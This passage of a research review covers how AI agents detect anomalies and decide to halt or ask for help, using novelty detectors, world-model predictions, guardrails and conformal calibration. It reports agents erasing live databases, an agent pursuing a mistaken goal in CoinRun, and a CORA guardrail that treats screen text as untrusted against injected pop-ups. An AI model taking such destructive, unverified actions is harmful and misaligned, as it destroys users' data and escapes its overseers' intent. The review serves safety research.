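Each gap is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The left side measures how unexpected the new image was. The right side measures how much the image helps the model when it has no memory to use. Suppose the three gaps are normally 1, 10 and 4. Since 1 is less than 10 − 4 = 6, there is no alarm. If a strange image changes the gaps to 7, 10 and 8, then 7 is greater than 10 − 8 = 2, and the agent can halt.

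Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world, four Atari games and four simulated control tasks. Its false alarm rate was 1% or less in every environment, while RIQN's averaged 31% in the Atari games and 28% in the control tasks. RIQN sometimes detected changes sooner, perhaps because it raised alarms so readily. The method detected invisible cars in the game Freeway immediately, but took an average of 46 steps to detect changed gravity in Seaquest.

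The check needs the newest image, so it can't assess an action before the agent takes it, but the alarm can still come early enough to prevent harm. When the researchers added lava to the grid world, the alarm usually came as soon as the lava was visible, and an agent that halted then could avoid stepping in it. With changed gravity, the agent gets no such warning before it acts.

In the same experiments, the detector raised a false alarm when an agent that had always walked through a door from left to right started on the other side. The agent had never seen the back of the door, so the detector flagged the door as novel. Training the agent from both sides raised the detector's accuracy in that test from 49% to 91%. If a world model is trained only on a skilled agent's behaviour, many ordinary things will be unfamiliar to it.

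Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, tested unfamiliar states separately from changed physics. Their detector trains five networks to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and raises an alarm if all five reconstructions are worse than a threshold. They compared it with PEDM and with UBOOD, an older method that measures the agent's epistemic uncertainty and so doesn't need to see the outcome. These are the AUROC scores:

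| Environment | Unfamiliar states: UBOOD | Unfamiliar states: transition estimation | Changed physics: UBOOD | Changed physics: PEDM | Changed physics: transition estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.583 | 0.632 | 0.714 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.877 | 0.936 | 0.376 | 0.853 | 0.860 |
| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.614 | 0.700 | 0.696 |
| CartPole | 0.755 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.737 |

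UBOOD was nearly as good as transition estimation at detecting unfamiliar states, and better in Pendulum. It was much worse at detecting changed physics, and on the four-legged robot it did worse than guessing. This fits the waxed floor example, since an agent has no reason to be uncertain about a situation that looks like those it trained on.

The guarantee in the title concerns the detection rate, but Prashant and colleagues set the threshold using only transitions from the training environment, so it's hard to see how that threshold could guarantee detection of new kinds of anomalies. They also acknowledge that requiring a high detection rate produces many false alarms.

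*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) is at the other extreme, with a detector that uses only two statistics. For each sensor, it calculates the mean of the last 10 readings and how similar the newest reading is to the others. If four readings are 5, 5, 5 and 5, the mean is 5 and the similarity is as high as possible. If they are 3, 7, 3 and 7, the mean is still 5 but the similarity is lower. The mean detects a shift in the overall level, and the similarity detects a change in the pattern.

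DEEDEE makes no predictions, but it did well on the correlated noise that PEDM had detected poorly. Its AUROC averaged 0.86 over the 12 sensor-noise tests in Aljaafari and colleagues' results, compared with 0.81 for DEXTER and 0.62 for PEDM. It trained in about two seconds, while DEXTER took 20 minutes. But on four of the five severe changes to a simulated robot arm, PEDM scored at least 0.95 and DEEDEE no more than 0.72. A designer with the resources to run both kinds of detector has a good reason to do so, as Nasvytis and colleagues also suggested.

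### The closest comparison so far

The broadest of these comparisons is also the most recent. Mittag and colleagues tested 15 detectors in six environments, with 10 separately trained agents in each. Their own detector, ACTI, starts from the idea that a normal transition has a characteristic direction in time. One model estimates how probable the next state is given the current state and action, and another estimates how probable the current state is given the next state and the same action. ACTI takes the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities and compares it with the normal difference at that point in a run:

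score = distance from the normal difference ÷ normal standard deviation

If the difference is usually 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and is now 5, the score is 3. ACTI then averages the last 20 scores.

| Detector | Sees the outcome before scoring? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the state | No | 0.827 |
| Reconstruction error of the state | No | 0.861 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the state and action | No | 0.862 |
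| Ensemble disagreement | No | 0.864 |
| PEDM | Yes | 0.917 |
| ACTI | Yes | 0.958 |

Among the detectors that could work before an action, the best input score (reconstruction error) and ensemble disagreement were practically tied. Each did better in three of the six environments. Letting a detector see the action's outcome helped considerably more than choosing between these two.

ACTI's use of the direction of time did not improve detection. When Mittag and colleagues removed the backward model, AUROC did not change significantly and the detector raised alarms sooner. They recommend this simpler version. Most of the benefit came from averaging over 20 steps, which added 0.04 to AUROC at medium severity. The standard detectors apparently had no such averaging, so ACTI's lead over them may be weak evidence that its signal is better.

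They also found a flaw in comparing the moments before an anomaly with the moments after it. A detector's score often rises during a run even if nothing goes wrong, for example because later movements are harder to predict, and researchers may mistake this drift for detection. Eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find anomalies in runs that contained none. In an earlier test, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the researchers instead compared each abnormal moment with the same moment in a matching normal run. Danesh and Fern, Nasvytis and colleagues, and Aljaafari and colleagues all compared moments within the same run, so drift may have inflated some of their higher scores.

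The tie between input and outcome signals also comes from a narrow set of anomalies. Only four kinds could be applied properly in all six environments, and three of them were corrupted observations. Mittag and colleagues created those three by altering recordings of normal runs. The agent never received the false readings, so they could not have caused it to make a mistake. The fourth kind, a stuck motor or control, did affect what happened. This is a sensible way to test detection, but it can't show which trigger prevents more harm.

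False alarms would be a problem even for ACTI, the best detector. With a threshold that caught 95% of abnormal moments, it also flagged 12.8% of normal ones, so an agent that halted at every alarm would stop on about one normal step in eight.

### The coin and the wall

All these tests change something about the sensors or the physics. An agent can also do the wrong thing when both are normal, because it has learned the wrong goal. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, and the agent learns to collect it about 95% of the time. If researchers then move the coin to a random place, the agent still avoids enemies and jumps over gaps, but it runs past the coin to the right wall, because it learned to reach the wall rather than the coin.

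*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first explicit demonstrations of an agent keeping its skills in a new situation but using them for the wrong goal. Trinh and colleagues then tested whether the agent could avoid this failure by asking for help from a mentor, a second agent trained with the coin in random places. Each time the first agent asked, the mentor chose one action and then handed back control. The researchers ran 1,000 levels with each trigger and compared the rewards at equal rates of asking.

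The first five triggers tested measured how unsure the agent was about its next action. One of them, MaxProb, makes the agent ask for help when its highest action probability is too low. All five did better than never asking, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked when it passed the coin. It mostly asked at the right wall, where the level had always ended in training but now did not.

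Deep SVDD, the detector that draws a boundary around normal data, did better with features from inside the agent's policy than with raw images. With raw images it barely improved on the action-based measures, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. Asking at random, with the same probability on every step, clearly beat all five action-based measures and roughly equalled the best version of Deep SVDD. The researchers suspect that random requests worked because many came early, before the agent had passed the coin.

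To find out how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two on levels with misplaced coins, which a real designer wouldn't have. Both did far better than the other triggers. The one that received the raw images fired on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received only the agent's internal features fired on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. It had learned to fire near ledges, where coins often were, apparently because the features contained no usable information about the coin.

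Plaut describes a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026) that changed the rules so that the mentor kept control for the rest of the level after the first request. MaxProb and asking with a fixed probability on every step now did best. Neither Deep SVDD nor an ensemble-based trigger beat the simplest baseline, deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

The new rule probably explains why MaxProb improved. A single action from the mentor helps little at the right wall, because the agent will run back to it. But a mentor who keeps control can return for the coin.

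Asking at a fixed rate works for a different reason. If the agent has a 1% chance of asking at each step, it has about a 39% chance of asking at least once in a level that it finishes in 50 steps. In a level that lasts 500 steps because the agent is stuck at the wall, the chance is over 99%. Most requests therefore come in levels where the agent is failing, although the trigger doesn't measure anything about the situation. As Plaut points out, this works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, a request made there would be too late.

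### Knowing what will happen but not whether it is wanted

Plaut suggests that the established detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those they were designed to find. A better detector might notice it, but the training levels would still not show whether the agent should go to the coin or the wall, since both goals earned the same rewards.

This also limits outcome triggers. A good world model could predict every jump correctly, including that the agent will pass over the coin and arrive at the wall. An ensemble of such models would agree, so their predictions would give the agent no reason to halt, even though it is uncertain which outcome people want. Plaut doesn't specify what the ensemble's members predicted, so the experiment may not have tested this directly, but the argument doesn't depend on the experiment. The coffee robot presents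 the same problem, because it may know that the vase will break.

In principle, models that also predict rewards could do better. One might predict a reward for the coin and another for the wall, and their disagreement would be a reason for the agent to ask for help. Cohen and Hutter's theoretical agent keeps every sufficiently probable explanation of its past rewards, so it could keep both of these. In practice, networks trained the same way may all learn to predict a reward for the wall.

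A check on predicted effects could help if it is given a separate statement of the goal. If the instruction is "get the coin" and the predicted result is an agent at the wall with the coin still behind it, the check can detect the mismatch. But the world model has to track the coin, and the instruction has to be clear. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in Claude Code's auto mode were similar misjudgements of what the user had agreed to.

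Another approach is to remove the ambiguity during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes that agents can train on levels where the intended and mistaken goals lead to different behaviour, and that the reward is reliable in those levels. For cases where every training level fits both goals, it refers readers to Trinh and colleagues' work on asking for help.

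### A test that would settle it

None of the detector comparisons above measures how much harm a trigger prevents, which could differ greatly from how many anomalies it detects. Suppose an agent meets 100 anomalies, of which 10 would cause an accident. One trigger stops the agent at 90 anomalies but at only one of the 10 dangerous ones. Another stops it at 60, including all 10. The first would score much higher on a detection benchmark, but the second would prevent ten times as many accidents.

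A useful test would compare input and outcome triggers on the same agent, before it acts, and let each trigger stop the action. The researchers would set the thresholds so that every trigger halted the same share of harmless actions, perhaps 1%, and count the remaining accidents. Seo and colleagues' experiment with a simulated car came fairly close to this. The car stayed safe more often with ensemble disagreement than with either novelty score. However, the filters did not reject equal shares of the safe states, and the danger was always a region missing from the training data, the kind of danger that disagreement detects best.

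The test should therefore include changed physics and faulty sensors as well as unfamiliar actions. It should also include accidents that become unavoidable some time before they happen. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) counted catastrophes in a version of CoinRun with lava, although it used ensembles to choose actions as well as to request help. Choosing actions with an ensemble did not significantly reduce catastrophes compared with a single agent. This is probably because an agent can't change course in the air after jumping towards lava, so it has to recognise the danger several steps before it lands.

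For mistaken goals, Plaut proposes a simple change to CoinRun that makes the agent die if it reaches the wrong goal. A trigger would then get credit only if it made the agent ask while it could still go back for the coin, rather than at the wall.

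## Whether predictions can be trusted where they are needed

The main objection to triggers based on predicted outcomes is that an agent's world model has the least relevant data in unfamiliar situations, which is when the agent most needs a good prediction. If a robot has only handled plastic cups, its model has no data on cups breaking, so it may not predict that a glass one could break.

A wrong prediction can still correctly trigger a halt if the model's uncertainty about it is high. Suppose two world models each make 1,000 predictions in an unfamiliar building, and each is wrong 400 times. Model A's uncertainty is high for 380 of its mistakes, so an agent that halts whenever uncertainty is high would act on only 20 wrong predictions. Model B's uncertainty is high for only 100 of its mistakes, so the same agent would act on 300.

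The objection is therefore strongest when a model is confidently wrong. For example, an ensemble may agree on the wrong speed for a car on a slippery road, or a world model may predict a familiar-looking result for a dangerous move. A check on predicted harm doesn't solve this problem, because it won't stop a dangerous action that the model confidently predicts is harmless.

### A test of predictive guardrails

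Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how much predictions help agents built on language models. They compared three arrangements:

- **No prediction.** The agent acts without help from a separate world model.
- **Optional prediction.** The agent can ask a world model about an action, and can ignore the answer.
- **Required prediction.** A guardrail modelled on SafePred checks each eligible action before it takes effect, and the agent must replace any action that the guardrail blocks.

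In the main tests, the same language model chose the actions and predicted their consequences.

The agents worked in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit contains digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report, with limits on which tools, files and information the agent may use. Its safety score falls as the agent breaks those limits, and its completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. IS-Bench contains household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. The researchers measured how often the agent finished these tasks, and how often it was confirmed to have finished them safely.

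| Agent | Predictions | Digital: safety | Digital: completion | Household: finished | Household: finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| | Optional | 73.4 | 84.4 | 77.6% | 24.2% |
| | Required | 85.1 | 82.4 | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.5 | 88.1 | 96.2% | 20.4% |
| | Optional | 70.1 | 88.2 | 96.8% | 20.0% |
| | Required | 72.2 | 88.2 | 92.6% | 33.0% |
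| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.4 | 85.7 | 98.7% | 28.3% |
| | Optional | 62.5 | 84.2 | 96.6% | 28.9% |
| | Required | 74.5 | 77.3 | 94.2% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.5 | 89.8 | 97.5% | 27.5% |
| | Optional | 75.1 | 83.3 | 95.0% | 22.0% |
| | Required | 78.3 | 85.2 | 94.0% | 26.0% |

In the digital workflows, requiring predictions raised the safety scores of all four agents by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but two of them completed noticeably less of their work. In the household tasks, only Gemini finished safely more often with required predictions.

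Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model in the household tasks, yet it finished safely 5.5 percentage points less often when the model was available. Qwen's safety score without predictions varied between 76.8 and 78.8 across three sets of digital runs.

On average, agents required to make predictions used 6.3 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) in the digital workflows as they did without predictions, and about 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. They used the extra tokens to make the predictions and revise blocked actions.

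Optional predictions used fewer resources but did little to improve safety. In the digital workflows, agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of unsafe-to-safe corrections never exceeded 20%.

A prediction can also wrongly reassure an agent. In one run, an agent consulted the world model before filing a compliance report because the filing would be irreversible. The world model predicted no violations, so the agent filed the report, but the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

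### Looking further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also used recordings of earlier runs to test how well seven models predicted whether a particular action would be risky, up to six actions ahead in the digital workflows and up to three in the household tasks. As with the drone's crash predictor, a model can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of the danger. Recall, the share of risky actions that the model flags, is therefore more important for deciding when to halt.

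For several predictors, recall fell sharply after the first action, even when overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model built to simulate agents' environments, had relatively steady recall when it evaluated later actions without first predicting the steps in between.

Part of this loss may have little to do with predicting consequences. Suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary, and publishes a version containing people's names. To flag the publication in advance, the predictor must predict that the agent will forget to remove the names. A trigger that checks again just before publication doesn't have to predict that. But waiting doesn't help when an early, harmless-looking step makes later damage unavoidable.

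In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in older language models. The models chose the correct next screen from two options 77% to 86% of the time, but only 50% to 65% of their plans for whole tasks matched the correct procedure. When the researchers gave them relevant tutorials, 85% to 95% of the plans matched. Some bad predictions therefore come from missing facts that an agent could look up.

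### Corrupted predictions

To find out why the required check improved safety, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions in five ways. In four, they kept the world model's classification of the action as risky or safe, but removed the explanation, damaged it, or replaced it with filler or unrelated text. In the fifth, they reversed the classification, so the guardrail tended to block actions the world model had classified as safe and allow those it had classified as risky.

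When unrelated text replaced the ordinary predictions, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM's safety score also rose with some of the corrupted explanations, while Gemini's fell. The researchers also replaced the prediction with the result of trying the action in a sandboxed copy of the environment.

| Guardrail's information | Qwen: safety | Qwen: completion | GLM: safety | GLM: completion | Gemini: safety | Gemini: completion |
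|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64.4 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 88.1 |
| Ordinary prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| Reversed judgment | 90.1 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 19.8 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

With the reversed judgment, all three agents had their highest safety scores in the table and completed very little. An agent that can't get its work done has fewer chances to break a rule. A guardrail can therefore appear to predict danger well when it is mostly preventing the agent from acting.

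The predictions may still have been useful. With ordinary predictions, Qwen's safety score rose by 8.3 points while its completion score fell by only 1.2, so inactivity is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The four corrupted explanations left the guardrail's decision to block or allow each action unchanged, so they show that an agent can become safer without a meaningful explanation, but not that a guardrail can block the wrong actions and still be useful. A guardrail that blocked the same share of actions at random would have been a helpful comparison.

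Replacing ordinary predictions with sandbox results raised Gemini's safety score by about 10 points and slightly improved its completion score, but made little difference to the safety of Qwen and GLM. This suggests that better information helps some agents more than others. Even a correct check of one action doesn't prevent the agent from doing something unsafe later.

Zhao and colleagues tested predicted risk as a trigger for halting, not novelty or the world model's uncertainty. In one household run, the guardrail first stopped an agent from pouring water near a live power strip. The agent tried to switch the strip off, but the simulation didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model now predicted a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The guardrail allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check. A measure of uncertainty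 might have caught the inconsistency between the two predictions, but the study gives no reason to think that an input-novelty trigger would have done better.

### Correcting a robot's world model

One reply to the objection is to measure how wrong the world model has recently been, instead of relying on its own uncertainty. Cao and Bansal do this with a filter that compares each state the world model predicted with the state inferred from the next camera image. The filter uses the recent errors to set a radius around the new prediction and looks for the least safe state within that radius. If that state is too dangerous, a fallback policy takes over.

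Suppose the world model predicts a state with a safety value of 0.4, and the fallback takes over at 0.15 or below. The value falls by 0.2 for each unit of distance towards danger. If recent errors give a radius of 0.5 around the predicted state, the lowest value within it is 0.3 and the robot carries on. If they give a radius of 1.5, the lowest value is 0.1 and the fallback takes over. Larger recent errors can therefore trigger the fallback even when the prediction is the same.

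Cao and Bansal tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the filter had fewer failures than the others, including UNISafe, and a similar success rate. They then made the world model less accurate by changing the length of its time steps or giving it old camera images. Their filter then had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished because its ensemble kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar.

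The researchers also had a real robot arm use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When they replayed sequences that had previously failed, but added a sudden forceful throw, both Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe prevented many of the failures. UNISafe could detect that the throw was unfamiliar. But when the camera images were 10 steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's. The old images looked ordinary, so the models in UNISafe's ensemble could agree on predictions that no longer matched the robot's position.

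These results show that an agent can respond to its confident mistakes, provided it survives the first few. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. The method suits a robot whose errors build up over several steps before an accident. It would not help with a single command that permanently deletes a database, because there might be no earlier error to learn from.

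### When confidence is informative

Another reply is that a model's confidence can sometimes be used to identify its bad predictions before anyone acts on them. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small language model to predict what would happen when an agent ran a machine-learning program. They trained it on records of about 497,000 programs, most of which had crashed or run out of time. Its predictions include the type of any error, the program's printed output, and the program's score on a validation test.

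The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the most likely type of result, such as a clean run or a particular error. Ko and colleagues tested the model on 1,700 new programs and divided the programs into five groups by confidence. Its predictions of the error type, the output and the score were each correct more often in the groups with higher confidence. Overall, the predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of the programs, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model they tested.

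The agent could therefore rely on confident predictions and run a program when confidence was low. Ko and colleagues set different thresholds for predicted successes and predicted failures. A failing program usually crashes within seconds, so checking it takes little time, whereas a successful one may train for much longer. The agent always ran a program that seemed likely to set a new best score, and never ran one that it expected to time out.

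Across five methods of searching for good programs, this rule cut the time spent running programs by 30% to 40% and broadly maintained the quality of the final results. In a separate test of one of the methods, it used 19% less running time than skipping programs at random, with similar final results. The confidence score therefore helped choose which programs to run, as well as reduce how many were run.

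When its confidence is low, Ko and colleagues' agent runs the program, because a failed experiment mainly wastes time. An agent about to change a live database should instead ask someone or test the change on a copy.

The evidence is also weaker for unfamiliar work. The 1,700 programs were new, but they belonged to the same 17 tasks as the training programs. On three tasks that the researchers had left out of training, the share of correct output predictions fell to 53.3%. The general-purpose models did worse still, but the drop supports the objection that predictions get worse where a model lacks experience. Ko and colleagues tested the relationship between confidence and accuracy on the familiar tasks, so it might not hold as well on unfamiliar ones. The model could still be a good trigger for checks if its confidence fell along with its accuracy, but if confidence stayed high, the agent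 would skip the checks it most needed.

### A test database that was really the live one

In July 2026, a coding agent erased a live database with a command that normally helps plan changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent was Claude Opus 5, and a developer had given it access to the database for a personal project. The agent was using a tool called Prisma to repair the database's structure. The details come from the developer, who described the incident on Reddit. Antipov's Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), covers the developer's account at length.

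The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For the comparison, Prisma can replay earlier changes in a disposable "shadow" database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), an article from Prisma's maker, explains that Prisma wiped the shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. The agent had entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, and two of the tables disappeared altogether. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

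An input-novelty trigger would probably not have fired, because the agent was working in an ordinary code repository and database changes are a common task. A detector that took both the state and the action as input might have flagged the use of a live address in the shadow field, but only if its features distinguished live addresses from disposable ones.

Ensemble disagreement would also have been unreliable, because the models would have agreed if they had all predicted that the command would compare two structures and leave the live data alone. Some disagreement would have been likely only if at least one model's prediction accounted for both the fact that Prisma erases the shadow database and the fact that this address belonged to the live database.

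A check on predicted effects needed the same two facts, much as predicting the loss of the home directory depended on knowing where the command pointed. The agent could have learned both before acting, by reading Prisma's documentation, which warned against using the same address for both databases, and by comparing the address with the one the website used. As with the tutorials in Mei and colleagues' tests, looking up a fact might have helped more than a better estimate of uncertainty.

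The agent that erased a rental-software company's database a few months earlier used a request whose name, unlike `migrate diff`, indicated a deletion. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an account from the hosting company, shows that the request was called `volumeDelete`. A rule requiring approval for every permanent deletion could have stopped it, however confident the agent was. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that the agent later admitted it hadn't checked whether the deletion would affect other environments. That explanation may not accurately describe how the agent made its choice, but the request's name was visible beforehand.

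Prediction error was the only signal that clearly would have fired in the July case, and something like it apparently did. Antipov reports that the agent stopped to check for damage and then told the developer it had destroyed the database. By then, halting could only prevent further damage.

A simple rule that blocked the command if the shadow address matched the live one could have prevented this accident without predicting anything. Prisma's newest version removes the shadow database altogether. For less obvious mistakes, an agent could first try the command in a sandbox that cannot reach the live system. If the agent had tested the same command with the same address and an open network connection, the test itself would have erased the database.

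## Whether conformal prediction can set the threshold

Conformal prediction sets a trigger's threshold from held-out data so that a stated error rate holds for new cases, as long as they resemble that data. It works with any score, including input novelty, disagreement between world models and predicted risk. Its value for halting depends on which error rate it limits, and that often isn't the rate of missed dangers.

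### A threshold from 99 trajectories

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses one part of the data to train the model and another part, the calibration data, to set the threshold. Suppose a robot's designers hold back 99 familiar trajectories, which are complete runs of a task. They give each one a score, such as the highest disagreement between world models at any step. They want at most 5% of new familiar trajectories to cause a halt. The rule for the threshold is:

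position in the ranking = (1 − error rate) × (number of calibration trajectories + 1), rounded up

Here that is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores.

This method assumes that a new familiar trajectory is exchangeable with the 99 calibration trajectories, which means that swapping any of them wouldn't change their joint probability. The new trajectory's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of exceeding it is at most 5%. This bound holds even if the world model is inaccurate.

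The method can work with very little data. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful runs for each task and an error rate of 5%. Since 0.95 × (19 + 1) = 19, the threshold was the 19th smallest score, which was the highest. At this error rate, 18 runs would have been too few, because the rule would still have required a 19th score.

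At a 5% error rate, a fleet that completes 10,000 familiar trajectories a day could average up to 500 halts a day from false alarms. The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have collected. If each set has 99 trajectories, about nine sets in ten give a long-run false alarm rate between 2% and 9%, or 200 to 900 false alarms a day. More calibration data would narrow that range.

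### Familiar cases only

The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar trajectories but does not ensure that the detector catches unfamiliar ones. A detector that scored every trajectory at random would meet the 5% limit but catch only about 5% of the dangerous trajectories.

UNISafe, the robot safety filter that treats high disagreement between world models as a failure, has this kind of guarantee. Seo and colleagues calibrated it only on familiar data, because examples of what the robot has never encountered are by definition unavailable. They acknowledge that the guarantee applies only to familiar data.

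Seo and colleagues also calibrate on whole trajectories instead of single steps, because each step depends on the ones before it and the steps within a run therefore aren't exchangeable. A hundred steps from one smooth run are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. They reduce each trajectory to a single number, the level that only a chosen share of its disagreement scores exceed, and apply the ranking rule to those numbers. If the chosen share is 5%, a familiar trajectory of 200 steps can have 10 steps above the threshold and still count as normal. The filter may therefore interfere with more than 5% of normal runs without breaking the guarantee. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) avoids this by using the highest score in each trajectory, so its limit covers any alarm during a run.

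UNISafe's calibrated threshold did work well in the simulated car test where the training data never entered the dangerous region. Seo and colleagues compared it with a higher and a lower threshold:

| Threshold | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| Raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |
| Lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |

The 95% in the first row is an experimental result and doesn't follow from the calibration. It depended on high disagreement in the dangerous region. When Cao and Bansal's car entered a slippery zone, disagreement stayed low, and a threshold calibrated on normal driving couldn't correct that. Prashant and colleagues' transition-estimation detector has the same limitation.

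### Calibrating a set of actions

An earlier system, KnowNo, calibrated the robot's choices instead. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. For example, someone might ask a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

1. A language model suggests four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
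2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a calibrated cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain, so the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

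Ren and colleagues set KnowNo's cut-off from 400 scenarios with known correct answers, using the probability the model gave to each correct answer. KnowNo's guarantee therefore limits mistakes, whereas UNISafe's limits false alarms. In new scenarios of the same kind, the robot completes the task at the chosen rate, provided the person it asks for help answers correctly. They also corrected for chance variation in the calibration set, so that the promised rate would hold for 99% of such sets. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

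For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated whole sequences, because the robot's earlier actions affect what it encounters later. They scored each sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step.

KnowNo checks whether the robot has probably understood what to do, but it doesn't predict what the action will cause. If the model gives the metal bowl a probability of 0.95, the robot puts the bowl in the microwave, even in an unfamiliar kitchen.

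### Calibrating outcomes for each action

A conformal method can also produce a set of likely outcomes for each action. The agent can then choose the action whose worst likely outcome is least bad. If the set for deleting a file runs from no loss to a loss of 1,000, and asking has a loss of 5, the agent asks.

Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, explain why the chosen action's prediction set can be unreliable even when each action's set is reliable separately. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions. Each action's set contains the true outcome in nine situations out of ten, but in every situation one of the ten sets leaves out the true outcome, a disaster. That action then appears to have the best worst case, so the agent chooses it and relies on a wrong set every time.

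Zheng and Jin require prediction sets to contain the true outcome at the stated rate for whichever action the agent chooses using them. In simulations and a real email-marketing experiment, their method met this requirement and led to better decisions than existing methods. Meeting it is harder for an agent that might do irreversible damage, because calibration requires records of what each action led to, and such records are scarce for actions that nobody wants to try.

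Even a guarantee for the chosen action can hold on average and still fail for a dangerous action. If an agent reads files 95% of the time and deletes them 5% of the time, its predictions can be right in 95% of cases overall and wrong for every deletion. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the stated rate to hold separately for each action. This is difficult because the prediction sets help determine which action the agent takes. Widening the set for deletions may make the agent delete less often, which changes the cases the set has to cover. The paper's method accounts for this feedback, but it applies to problems in which the action doesn't change the unknown fact, such as which disease a patient has.

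### Calibrating the rate of harm

Conformal risk control limits average harm directly. It uses calibration cases in which someone has labelled each proposed action as harmful or harmless, and sets the most permissive threshold for which:

(harmful actions that the threshold would let through + 1) / (number of calibration actions + 1) ≤ chosen limit

The added 1 in the numerator treats the next action as harmful, since nobody knows yet whether it is. With 99 calibration actions and a limit of 5%, the threshold can let through up to four harmful actions, because (4 + 1)/100 is 5%. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 labelled actions. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) explains that the standard method also requires that greater caution never increases the loss. Tightening the threshold meets this condition because it can only reduce the set of actions the agent executes.

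If the limit were too high, conformal risk control would let every action through. In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 actions (0.2%) were harmful, so an agent with no trigger already meets a limit of 1%.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate mobile phones. A model called the Guardian gives each proposed tap, swipe or typed message a risk score from 0 to 1, based on the user's goal, the current screen and the recent steps. Because it scores the particular action, it can give "Cancel" and "Confirm Transfer" different scores on the same screen. The agent carries out actions that score at or below the calibrated threshold. A second model, the Diagnostician, examines the others and recommends that the agent reconsider, ask the user or abort. Both models treat text on the screen as untrusted, so that a malicious pop-up can't replace the user's goal.

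With 1,075 held-out cases and a limit of 5%, the calibrated threshold let the agent execute 89.95% of actions, and 2.42% of all actions were both executed and harmful. In a test of the Diagnostician at the same threshold, the agent executed 93.30% of actions, and the harm rate was 5.67%, above the limit. This is probably because the Diagnostician let some rejected actions go ahead, and the calibration covered only the Guardian's threshold. If both tests counted harm in the same way, nearly all of the extra actions executed were harmful.

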